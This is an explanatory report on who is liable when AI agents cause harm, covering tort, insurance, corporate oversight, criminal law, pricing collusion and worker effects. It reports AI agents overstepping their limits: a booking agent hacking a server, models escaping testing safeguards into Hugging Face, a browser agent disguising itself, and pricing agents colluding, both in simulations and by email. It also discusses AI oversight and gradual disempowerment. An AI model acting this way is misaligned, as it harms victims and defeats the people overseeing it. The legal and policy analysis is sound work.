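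The group's other concern was that an agent's harm can spread without any clear limit. It mentioned capping the amount of liability or restricting it to victims one or two steps away from the agent. A cap of $250,000, shared in proportion, would cover half of everyone's losses. Under a one-step limit, Z might recover its whole $300,000 and its customers nothing, because thieves stood between the customers and the agent. If lawmakers want a limit, a cap that pays individuals first would be better, because Z can buy insurance more easily than they can.

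### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability is strict, but the victim has to show that the product was defective. The IMDA paper notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, even when customers use it online, and developers can't use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person.

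It also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut that presumption. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence.

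The larger gap is that the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or allow companies to claim. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. In the class-booking case, the directive would not cover Z's lost business or its customers' stolen money. If the victims had no other claim, they would recover none of the $500,000.

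The rules suit the heater fire much better. A customer whose kitchen burns down can claim from the heater's manufacturer, or from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The retailer would be liable under the directive only in limited cases, for instance if it could not name its supplier when asked. The same rules apply whether an employee or an AI agent chose the heater.

### What California's AB 316 bars

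Under AB 316, a California statute in effect since 1 January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence, and can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. A Senate amendment of September 2025 clarified this, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The statute also creates no new duty, so the claimant has to prove the same case as before.

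A defendant can normally escape liability if some independent force came between its conduct and the harm, and a company might have claimed that its AI agent was such a force. California law rules out that argument. If Company Y were sued there, it could not deny causing the hack on the grounds that the agent chose it by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a booking assistant hacking a server, or that the model developer was mainly to blame.

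These arguments rest on much the same facts, so judges will have to decide where the barred argument ends and the permitted ones begin. AB 316 therefore helps victims most when a careless defendant wants to blame the software, and doesn't help them if everyone was careful.

### Suing the vendor

Victims often do better if they can sue the software's maker, which tends to have more money than its customers and can fix the fault for all of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is trying to do this over hiring software. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and alleges that its screening discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of their job of rejecting applicants. "Agent" here has its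 older legal meaning of a person or company that acts for another.

In 2025, the judge also provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone. If the theory succeeds, an applicant could sue one vendor instead of 100 employers. But the theory depends on discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, so it would not help a stranger like Z.

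Vendors use their contracts to limit their liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest makers of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Software contracts also often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $500 a month for its agent, such a cap would limit its claim against the vendor to about $6,000, however large the loss.

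Someone who didn't sign the contract isn't bound by these terms and can still sue the vendor. But some contracts make the customer reimburse the vendor for such claims, so the retailer might pay for a flaw in a model that it could neither inspect nor repair. A large chain can negotiate other terms, for example that the vendor pays when the agent breaks the law against its instructions, but a corner shop usually has to accept the standard terms or do without the agent. Singapore and some other countries limit unfair disclaimers, but the working group wasn't sure how those limits apply to AI agents.

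In October 2026, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could, if passed, make both developers and deployers liable when their agents hack someone. Existing federal law lets hacking victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but it generally requires intentional or knowing access, and nobody at Company Y meant to hack Z.

### Will an insurer pay?

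Liability is worth little to a victim if the defendant can't pay, so compensation often depends on insurance. General liability policies have become less certain to cover accidents caused by AI, though many businesses assume they cover accidents of any cause. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion of claims arising from almost any use of AI, for some professional and management policies.

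Most AI agents run on generative models, so a generative AI exclusion could well apply to them. The retailer in the earlier example owes a fire victim $3 million and has $1 million of its own. With a $5 million policy, the victim would be paid in full. But if the policy excludes harm arising from generative AI, the insurer may argue that the fire arose from the agent's choice of heater, and the retailer would reply that faulty wiring caused it. If the insurer won, the victim would be $2 million short.

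These exclusions are optional, and a few insurers now sell separate cover for AI failures. A business should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers what its agent does, including acts nobody authorised. Insurers can also make accidents less likely by charging more for an agent that can sign contracts without approval. To price this risk well, they need records of past losses, and few exist yet for AI agents.

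### Should the law treat agents like dogs?

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose borrowing from medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
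|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have copied |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

Weinstock would make owners pay for the harm done by AI agents he calls "dogs" and have regulators keep those he calls "wolves" away from anything dangerous. He also suggests digital dog tags that identify each agent's owner and permissions. For harm by agents that nobody can trace, he proposes industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds.

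Sorting agents this way is less useful than it looks because it has to happen before anyone knows what the agent will do. Alice's assistant would have been classed as a Pomeranian until it hacked Z. The article also presents the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but losing control of an agent is different from having no owner, and OpenAI is easy to identify and has plenty of money.

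A better approach comes from animal law, where English judges traditionally held a dog's keeper strictly liable only if the keeper knew the dog was dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would not be strictly liable for the first hack by a type of agent, but would be for later ones. The first victim would still go unpaid, which is why a compensation fund matters. A levy of $5 a year on each of a million agents would cover ten $500,000 accidents a year, but a flat levy would make careful companies subsidise careless ones.

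### Can a penalty deter an AI agent?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to act directly on agents as well as on people. They imagine a home assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

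The proposed "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run, is meant to accomplish two tasks. The first, called thin identity, is to link each action to a responsible human. The second, called thick identity, is to tell the agents themselves apart, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. Every valid action would need a digital certificate that identifies the A-corp, and through it the owners. The A-corp resembles the AIC in Delaware's draft bill.

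Their case for penalties doesn't require agents to have feelings. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If breaking the law means the A-corp loses those resources, a competent agent will avoid it, and will be careful about which other agents it lets spend the A-corp's money.

The certificates would help victims find someone to sue. They are less certain to deter harmful acts, because an A-corp can't lose more than it has. Suppose an A-corp with $20,000 could gain $15,000 from a hack that causes $500,000 of damage, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If caught, it would lose at most $35,000, which is its original money plus the gain. The expected penalty is therefore at most $3,500, so the hack is worth the risk. If the A-corp held $500,000 or more, the expected penalty would be about $50,000, and a rational agent would refrain.

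Many of today's agents also lack the competence the argument depends on. Luna forgot its own staff handbook, and an agent that forgets a fine will not learn from it. A penalty might work better on an agent that keeps reliable records and plans months ahead.

Even an effective deterrent sometimes fails, and the people harmed need more than the $20,000 the A-corp has left. Arbel and colleagues would let the law hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but Z would have to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim. Requiring every A-corp to carry enough insurance would help Z more and give the insurer a reason to check the agent before it starts work.

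## Which people inside the firm are personally answerable?

When an AI agent causes harm, the company usually pays rather than the people who run it. Directors, officers and managers can be personally liable, but mostly for supervising the agent badly. They can also go to prison, but for most serious crimes a prosecutor must prove that somebody knew about the wrongdoing or intended it.

### Why a company's payment may not deter its managers

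Suppose the heater retailer's operations chief can save the company $400,000 a year by letting the purchasing agent choose suppliers without a safety check. Her bonus is a tenth of the saving. The change also creates a 5% chance each year of a fire that would cost the company $10 million, or $500,000 a year on average. After paying her bonus, the company is $140,000 a year worse off on average. If she owns 1% of the shares, she bears $1,400 of that loss and receives a $40,000 bonus.

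She has other reasons to be careful. She could lose her job over a fire, and some companies reclaim bonuses. But a fire happens in only one year out of 20, and she may work somewhere else by then. The conflict is much smaller in a shop whose owner runs it, because the owner loses their own money if they make a mistake.

Some officials already sue individuals as well as companies. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models unless a third party has approved its safeguards. The civil suit is based on consumer protection law, and its claims are unproven.

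### What directors and officers have to watch

Delaware's courts set the most influential rules on what directors must supervise. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health care company that had paid about $250 million after employees allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. Under later rulings, a board breaches this duty if it sets up no system or consciously ignores the one it has. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

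*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board accused of having no system for overseeing food safety. Three people died after an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had seen repeated positive tests, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such results. The directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue because food safety was the central risk for a company that made only ice cream.

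In January 2023, a Delaware judge confirmed that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, in a case about the former head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. An officer's duty mainly covers his or her own area and includes reporting serious warning signs to the chief executive or the board. In March, the judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the problem.

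These cases concern human employees, so it is uncertain how courts would apply them to AI agents. *Marchand* suggests that a board needs to know most about the agents that handle the company's central risks. The heater retailer's directors could leave stock levels to an agent with little discussion. Before they let it choose suppliers, they should probably find out what it can sign, how similar agents have failed, who checks fire safety, and which problems managers must report to the board.

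Directors also may not knowingly let the company profit from breaking the law. If the board learns that the company's pricing agent has agreed on minimum prices with a competitor and leaves the agent running because profits are up, the directors breach their duty of loyalty.

Even a successful shareholder claim does not compensate victims, such as a customer whose kitchen burned down. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the directors pay the damages to the company.

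### Can a board follow an agent's advice without checking it?

Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on advice from other people they reasonably believe to be experts and the company chose with care. An AI agent isn't an officer or an employee, and a court would probably not count it as a person with expertise. If the retailer's finance chief checks an agent's forecast and presents it as her own, the directors can rely on her report. They take a greater risk if they ask the agent whether to buy a rival chain and vote as it recommends.

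The closest precedent is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Directors approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, largely because of a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and didn't ask how he had arrived at the price. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. A board that accepts an agent's figure without asking where it came from would make much the same mistake.

Directors would probably not pay damages for carelessness, because Delaware has let companies waive that liability since 1986 and most large companies have done so. The waiver doesn't cover bad faith, so claims like the one in *Marchand* still matter.

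### Named managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers regime makes named people responsible for particular jobs. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. A regulator must approve each person who holds a key function, such as chief risk officer, and the firm must write down what each one is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager in charge of that part of the business, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

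In 2023, for example, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer at TSB, a bank that locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018 when it moved to a new computer system. Abarca had not made sure that the bank properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. (Regulators had already fined the bank itself £48.65 million.)

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that rules like these assume knowledge and control that managers may no longer have. A user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it, and may do so in ways no employee would. The manager may also know little about the model's flaws. The developer may keep them secret for commercial reasons or be unaware of them, and some appear only when several companies' software works together. They also quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report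 for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which recognises that regulators might struggle to identify anyone who was responsible in practice.

Close supervision may not solve this. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told US senators in September that agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail. He added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

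One reply, as with the responsibility gap, is that the manager did control the decision to use the agent. Before using it, she could have tested it, capped its payments and arranged a way to stop it. Reed and colleagues consider a version of this reply that compares the agent to a machine or a human representative that the firm has chosen. They answer that legal responsibility for a machine's failures depends on what people could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

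That is a fair limit, and the regime is still strong. To fine Abarca, the regulator only had to show that he had not done enough checking, not that he could have predicted exactly how the new system would fail. A manager who gives an untested agent access to customers' accounts could be liable on the same ground. If she tests it thoroughly and it still does something nobody expected, she has taken reasonable steps and the regulator can't fine her, so only the bank answers for the harm.

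The reply is weaker for a manager who inherited the agent from a predecessor, or whose supplier replaced the model overnight. The bank could fix this by having her decide every few months, and after each major update, whether to keep using the agent.

### When nobody knew about the crime

Criminal law has a harder problem with AI agents, which arises in four steps:

1. Most serious crimes, such as fraud and hacking, require a guilty state of mind, usually knowledge or intent.
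2. A company has no mind, so the law attributes a person's state of mind to it. American federal courts can use that of almost any employee who was doing their job and meant to benefit the company. English courts usually need someone more senior.
3. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules don't let a court attribute the agent's "intent" to the company.
4. If the agent acts and no employee knows, the company may have no guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor can't convict it.

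The retailer's pricing agent might agree by email with a rival's agent not to sell a popular heater below $35. A sales manager who made that deal could face criminal charges in the United States, and so could the retailer, even if the directors knew nothing. But if the agent made it and nobody read the emails, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone knowingly joined the agreement.

This changes once a manager reads the emails and leaves the agent running. Deliberately avoiding the emails doesn't help, because courts treat people who avoid confirming a probable crime as if they knew about it. But a manager who just neglects to read them may be safe, so a test based on knowledge gives firms little reason to check the emails.

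The July attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem. A person who knowingly broke in that way would have committed a crime, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the question more complex when an agent does it. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a possible route to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Part of the act covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without permission and recklessly causes damage. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the models escaped through a link to outside software. A prosecutor could call that setup reckless. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 1991 ruling against Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him.

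The comparison with Morris is imperfect because he meant his program to enter other people's computers, while nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the models to enter Hugging Face's. This difference matters because the statute requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. In June, the president ordered prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted hacking, but the order can't change what they have to prove.

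Intent is easier to prove when a company builds its agent to enter a particular system. Baker McKenzie describes a civil case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent. The agent allegedly used customers' accounts to reach password-protected pages and disguised itself as an ordinary visitor. A court ordered the developer to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

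### Ways to close the gap

Legislators could change what a prosecutor has to prove, and the main options differ in whom they punish.

| Remedy | What the prosecutor would have to show | Who faces punishment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed intent | The agent did it, and a careful person could have foreseen the result | The company | Probably unusable in American criminal trials |
| Failure to prevent | The agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it; the company can then prove that it took reasonable precautions | The company | May reward good paperwork |
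| Hawley-Murphy bill | The company ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage, or built one without reasonable safeguards | Operators and developers | Covers only hacking |

Delaware's draft bill on AICs relies on presumed intent, which could help in a lawsuit over money but would be hard to use in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his acts, because the prosecution must prove intent.

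Britain already has several failure-to-prevent offences. Since September 2025, a large organisation can be convicted if an employee, or someone else acting for it, commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. This applies even if the directors didn't know about the fraud. But a person has to commit the fraud, so the offence doesn't cover an AI agent that lies to a supplier without anyone's knowledge. To cover that, legislators would have to extend the offence to acts that would be fraud if a person had done them with the same information.

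An extended offence of this kind looks like the best option for companies that use agents. It would give them a reason to read the pricing agent's emails, and a careful company could defend itself. But a company may prepare its defence instead of preventing crime. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record is useful if somebody acted on the risks, but a court should give it little weight if the company listed them and went ahead anyway. Under this offence, the retailer's shareholders would also pay the fine and its operations chief would keep her bonus.

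### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the federal hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

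The words "had reason to know" may matter most, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not testing what its agent can do. Hawley had described the proposal more narrowly a few days earlier. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and still fail to create safeguards.

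The test for operators is less clear. According to MeriTalk's summary of the bill, the agent itself must be reckless, which a jury would probably struggle to judge. Hawley had written about users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which jurors could judge much as they judge dangerous driving. If the test is the user's recklessness, the retailer might be liable if it gave an agent passwords to a supplier's system and set no limits, but probably not if it set good limits and the agent found a way around them.

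Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But operators and developers are usually companies, and it is unclear what a prosecutor would need to prove against a chief executive personally. The bill also wouldn't cover the $35 price agreement or a lie to a supplier, since neither involves hacking.

The bill is not law, and its wording could still change. MeriTalk reported in its headline that the senators were introducing it, but LaCasse reported on 2 October, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, that they had announced plans to introduce it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed.

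At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that the need to prove intent could limit criminal law, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He preferred strict liability, and LaCasse reports that he would impose it on developers and deployers for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents. The company would still pay, rather than the people who run it.

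### What large companies disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has put anyone in charge of its agents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

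This was an easy test, because a company passed by recognising a risk even if it described no response, so the figures don't show how many companies name a responsible manager or limit what their agents may do. Probably few companies publish both, since one that mentions no AI risk is unlikely to announce who manages it. Some may have good rules that they keep private. The researchers collected the documents in early 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face gave companies a reason to write more.

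Most companies have no common standard for what to report about AI. A mandatory one might change how they behave as well as what they publish. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to European ones, after reporting became mandatory. A similar rule could require large companies to name the executive responsible for their AI agents and describe what the agents may do without approval. Companies should probably disclose exact spending limits only to a regulator, because fraudsters could exploit knowing, for example, that nobody checks payments below $25,000.

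### Naming someone who can stop the agent

A company can comply with a naming rule and still name the wrong person. The retailer might list a junior analyst as the "owner" of its purchasing agent, even though the operations chief chose the agent and collects the bonus. The analyst can read the agent's logs, but she needs the operations chief's permission to switch it off. If the agent buys 5,000 faulty heaters, the analyst becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she could not control.

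American food law has a better test. An executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and did not can be convicted without proof that he intended it or took part in it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left the cleaning to subordinates, although an earlier inspection elsewhere had shown that this arrangement could fail. The Court accepted that someone who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation would have a defence.

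If this test were applied to agents, the operations chief would be answerable and the analyst would not. Prison would be too harsh for someone who made an honest mistake, but a fine larger than her $40,000 bonus would change her incentives. The retailer can check in advance whether it has named the right person by asking her to switch the agent off on an ordinary working day without consulting anyone. If she can't, or if her boss can order it back on before hearing her reasons, the retailer should name her boss instead.

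## What could widespread automated firms do to workers, markets and public control?

If one heater retailer hands its purchasing, pricing and staffing to AI agents, unhappy customers can shop elsewhere, and unhappy workers can look for a job with a manager who will listen to them. Both groups have fewer alternatives as other retailers do the same. Some effects therefore appear only when many firms remove people, and checking one firm's agents, however carefully, would not reveal them.

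### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed current evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and finds no economy-wide job loss linked to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

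For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and 110 in the others. 89 is 19% less than 110, but this doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. About half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and most of the adjustment seems to come from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave.

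In 2025, Google economists attributed the original findings to interest rates rather than AI, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist their work. Other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

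But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. The researchers call their results descriptive, so the 19% figure is a reason for concern about young workers, but how much AI contributed to it is still unknown.

Even if AI explains only part of the gap, it could create a problem that no single firm has much reason to fix. A retailer that stops training junior buyers can hire experienced ones from competitors. But if every retailer stops training them, in 15 years there may be few people left who have placed enough orders to recognise a bad one. Firms would then struggle to find anyone able to review what their AI agents buy.

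### Keeping a job but losing a say in it

Workers can also keep their jobs but lose influence over them. At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna set the rota and cancelled shifts, but the staff could still turn to people at Andon Labs, who sorted out the pay.

Suppose a chain replaces its 100 shift managers with an agent and keeps its 2,000 shop assistants. Employment statistics would count the 100 lost jobs, but not the 2,000 people who no longer have a manager they can ask for Friday off. The agent may well grant more of these requests than the managers did, and without favouritism. But if it applies a bad rule from head office, the assistants may not know who wrote the rule or how to get it changed. Quitting does little to help them if the other chains in town use the same scheduling software.

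Bans on automated dismissal don't limit how software assigns shifts. German law goes further by requiring employers whose staff have elected a works council to get the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. This gives workers influence over the system's rules, which probably matters more to them than a right to appeal against each shift.

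### How prices stay high without an agreement

Competition normally keeps prices down because a seller can win customers by charging less. Pricing software can weaken this incentive by responding quickly.

Suppose two retailers each sell 100 heaters a week at $35. Each heater costs them $20, so each retailer makes $1,500 a week. If one cuts its price to $33 and takes every customer, it sells 200 heaters and makes $2,600 a week until the other matches the cut. After that, each sells 100 again and makes $1,300.

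The cut therefore gains the first retailer $1,100 a week until its rival responds, then costs it $200 a week. If a human manager takes four weeks to respond, the retailer gains $4,400, and the lower price takes another 22 weeks to cancel that gain. If an agent responds within a day, the retailer gains about $157 and is worse off within a week. Two agents that work this out will both stay at $35. They can do this without contacting each other, whereas agents in Andon Labs' simulations fixed prices by email.

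*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models behave like this. Two agents, each working for a different firm, set prices over 300 rounds. Each could read both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and leave itself notes for the next round. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate with its competitor or avoid a price war.

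The product in the experiment cost the firms $1. Under the experiment's demand formula, the competitive price was about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about $1.92. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 consistently ended above the competitive price. In 21 runs, their instructions repeated that profit was the main goal, and in another 21, the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The emphasis on profit led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

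To see whether the agents' notes were the cause, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence another agent had written about avoiding price wars, and resumed it. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the change. On average, agents also followed a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Economists expect this pattern when sellers punish undercutting.

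The researchers report that the GPT-4 results held with the much newer GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of each product to sell divided the market among themselves.

How a firm sets up its agent seems to affect prices as much as the model does. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of 28 pairings of older pricing algorithms were pricing near cost. Language model agents that set a new price every round after reading both sellers' past prices could keep prices high. But when agents worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their plans only every 25 rounds, competition pushed prices down towards cost. A regulator who examined only the model and its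 instructions could therefore miss the reason for a high price.

Most of these results come from simulated markets with two sellers. A heater retailer may face 30 competitors, and high prices are harder to sustain when any one of them can start a price war. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may have differed from others in ways unrelated to their software.

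### Rents, hotel rooms and the missing agreement

The main American law against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, requires some form of agreement. Courts don't treat matching prices alone as a violation if each competitor independently decided that the price was profitable. Two retailers whose agents watch each other's websites and keep their prices at $35 probably haven't broken this law, although their customers pay as much as they would if the retailers had agreed on the price.

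Courts have more grounds for finding an agreement when competitors share a pricing tool. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests allege that casino hotels in Atlantic City sent current, nonpublic prices and occupancy data to the same software, which recommended their room rates. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels. In July 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it, finding that the allegations, which the guests must still prove, could support an agreement made through the software.

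Hotel staff could override the software. But according to the complaint, the hotels charged the recommended rate about 90% of the time, reserved overrides for extreme circumstances and received scores for how often they used them. The court thought this supported the guests' case, so a firm that discourages reviewers from overriding a pricing tool may be creating evidence against itself. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about the same software in Las Vegas. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, not to a disagreement about the law.

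The largest dispute is over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued it in 2024, alleging that it pooled landlords' private data. They also alleged that it pushed property managers to accept its recommendations automatically, according to Oregon Business Report's *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (2026). RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set current rents, to train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old, and to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. A judge has approved the settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

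The states are still suing, and a judge has refused to dismiss their case. In October 2026, another judge approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 property companies, which deny breaking the law, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The renters' case against RealPage continues. Also in October, customers sued McDonald's over a system that allegedly uses sales data from independent franchisees to recommend menu prices. McDonald's disputes that the system replaces the franchisees' own decisions, according to National Law Review's *When Does a Burger Chain's Pricing Tool Become Price Fixing?*.

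All these cases involve a shared tool. Several states have passed new pricing laws, but most apply only to pricing that involves a shared tool, private information or a particular industry. The table shows why these laws probably wouldn't cover two separate agents that read public heater prices. It draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and, for New York's rent law, on Squire Patton Boggs.

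| Law | What it restricts | Why the heater agents probably escape |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325, from January 2026 | Shared pricing tools that use competitors' data, if there is a conspiracy or someone coerces a seller to adopt the price | Separate tools, no conspiracy and no coercion |
| New York's rent law, from December 2025 | Rent-setting software that several landlords share | They don't set rents |
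| Connecticut's rent law, from January 2026 | Rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data | They don't set rents, and they read public prices |
| New York's disclosure law, from November 2025 | Unlabelled prices based on a customer's personal data | Every customer sees the same price |

The legal position would be less clear if both agents ran on the same developer's model, because the model might count as a shared tool in California. A court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion.

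Legislators could instead slow price changes. If each retailer could change its prices only once a week, a price cut would bring in up to $1,100 before the other retailer could respond, instead of $157. New Jersey's new grocery law mainly targets pricing based on personal data, but it also limits some cost-based price differences to one change every 24 hours. But a weekly limit would also delay price cuts when costs fall, and pricing agents that give enough weight to future profits might still learn to avoid price wars.

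Companies can do some of this work themselves. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division has told them to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). Knowing this helps most with shared tools. A retailer with its own agent should also test how the agent responds when a competitor cuts its price.

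### Would institutions still need people?

The largest worry about automated firms is political. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy and government without any AI system seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable. Applied to business, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and cooperate.
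2. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments need people less.
3. Firms and countries that replace people gain an advantage, so others follow.
4. Those who benefit use their money and influence to shape the rules, which makes voting and regulation less effective.
5. People then find it very hard to regain the influence they have lost.

A strike shows how the first two steps work. If the heater retailer's buyers, drivers and shop staff walk out, the shops close and the owners have to negotiate. If agents do the buying and machines do the deliveries, the shops may stay open. The workers still have the right to strike, but it gives them less bargaining power.

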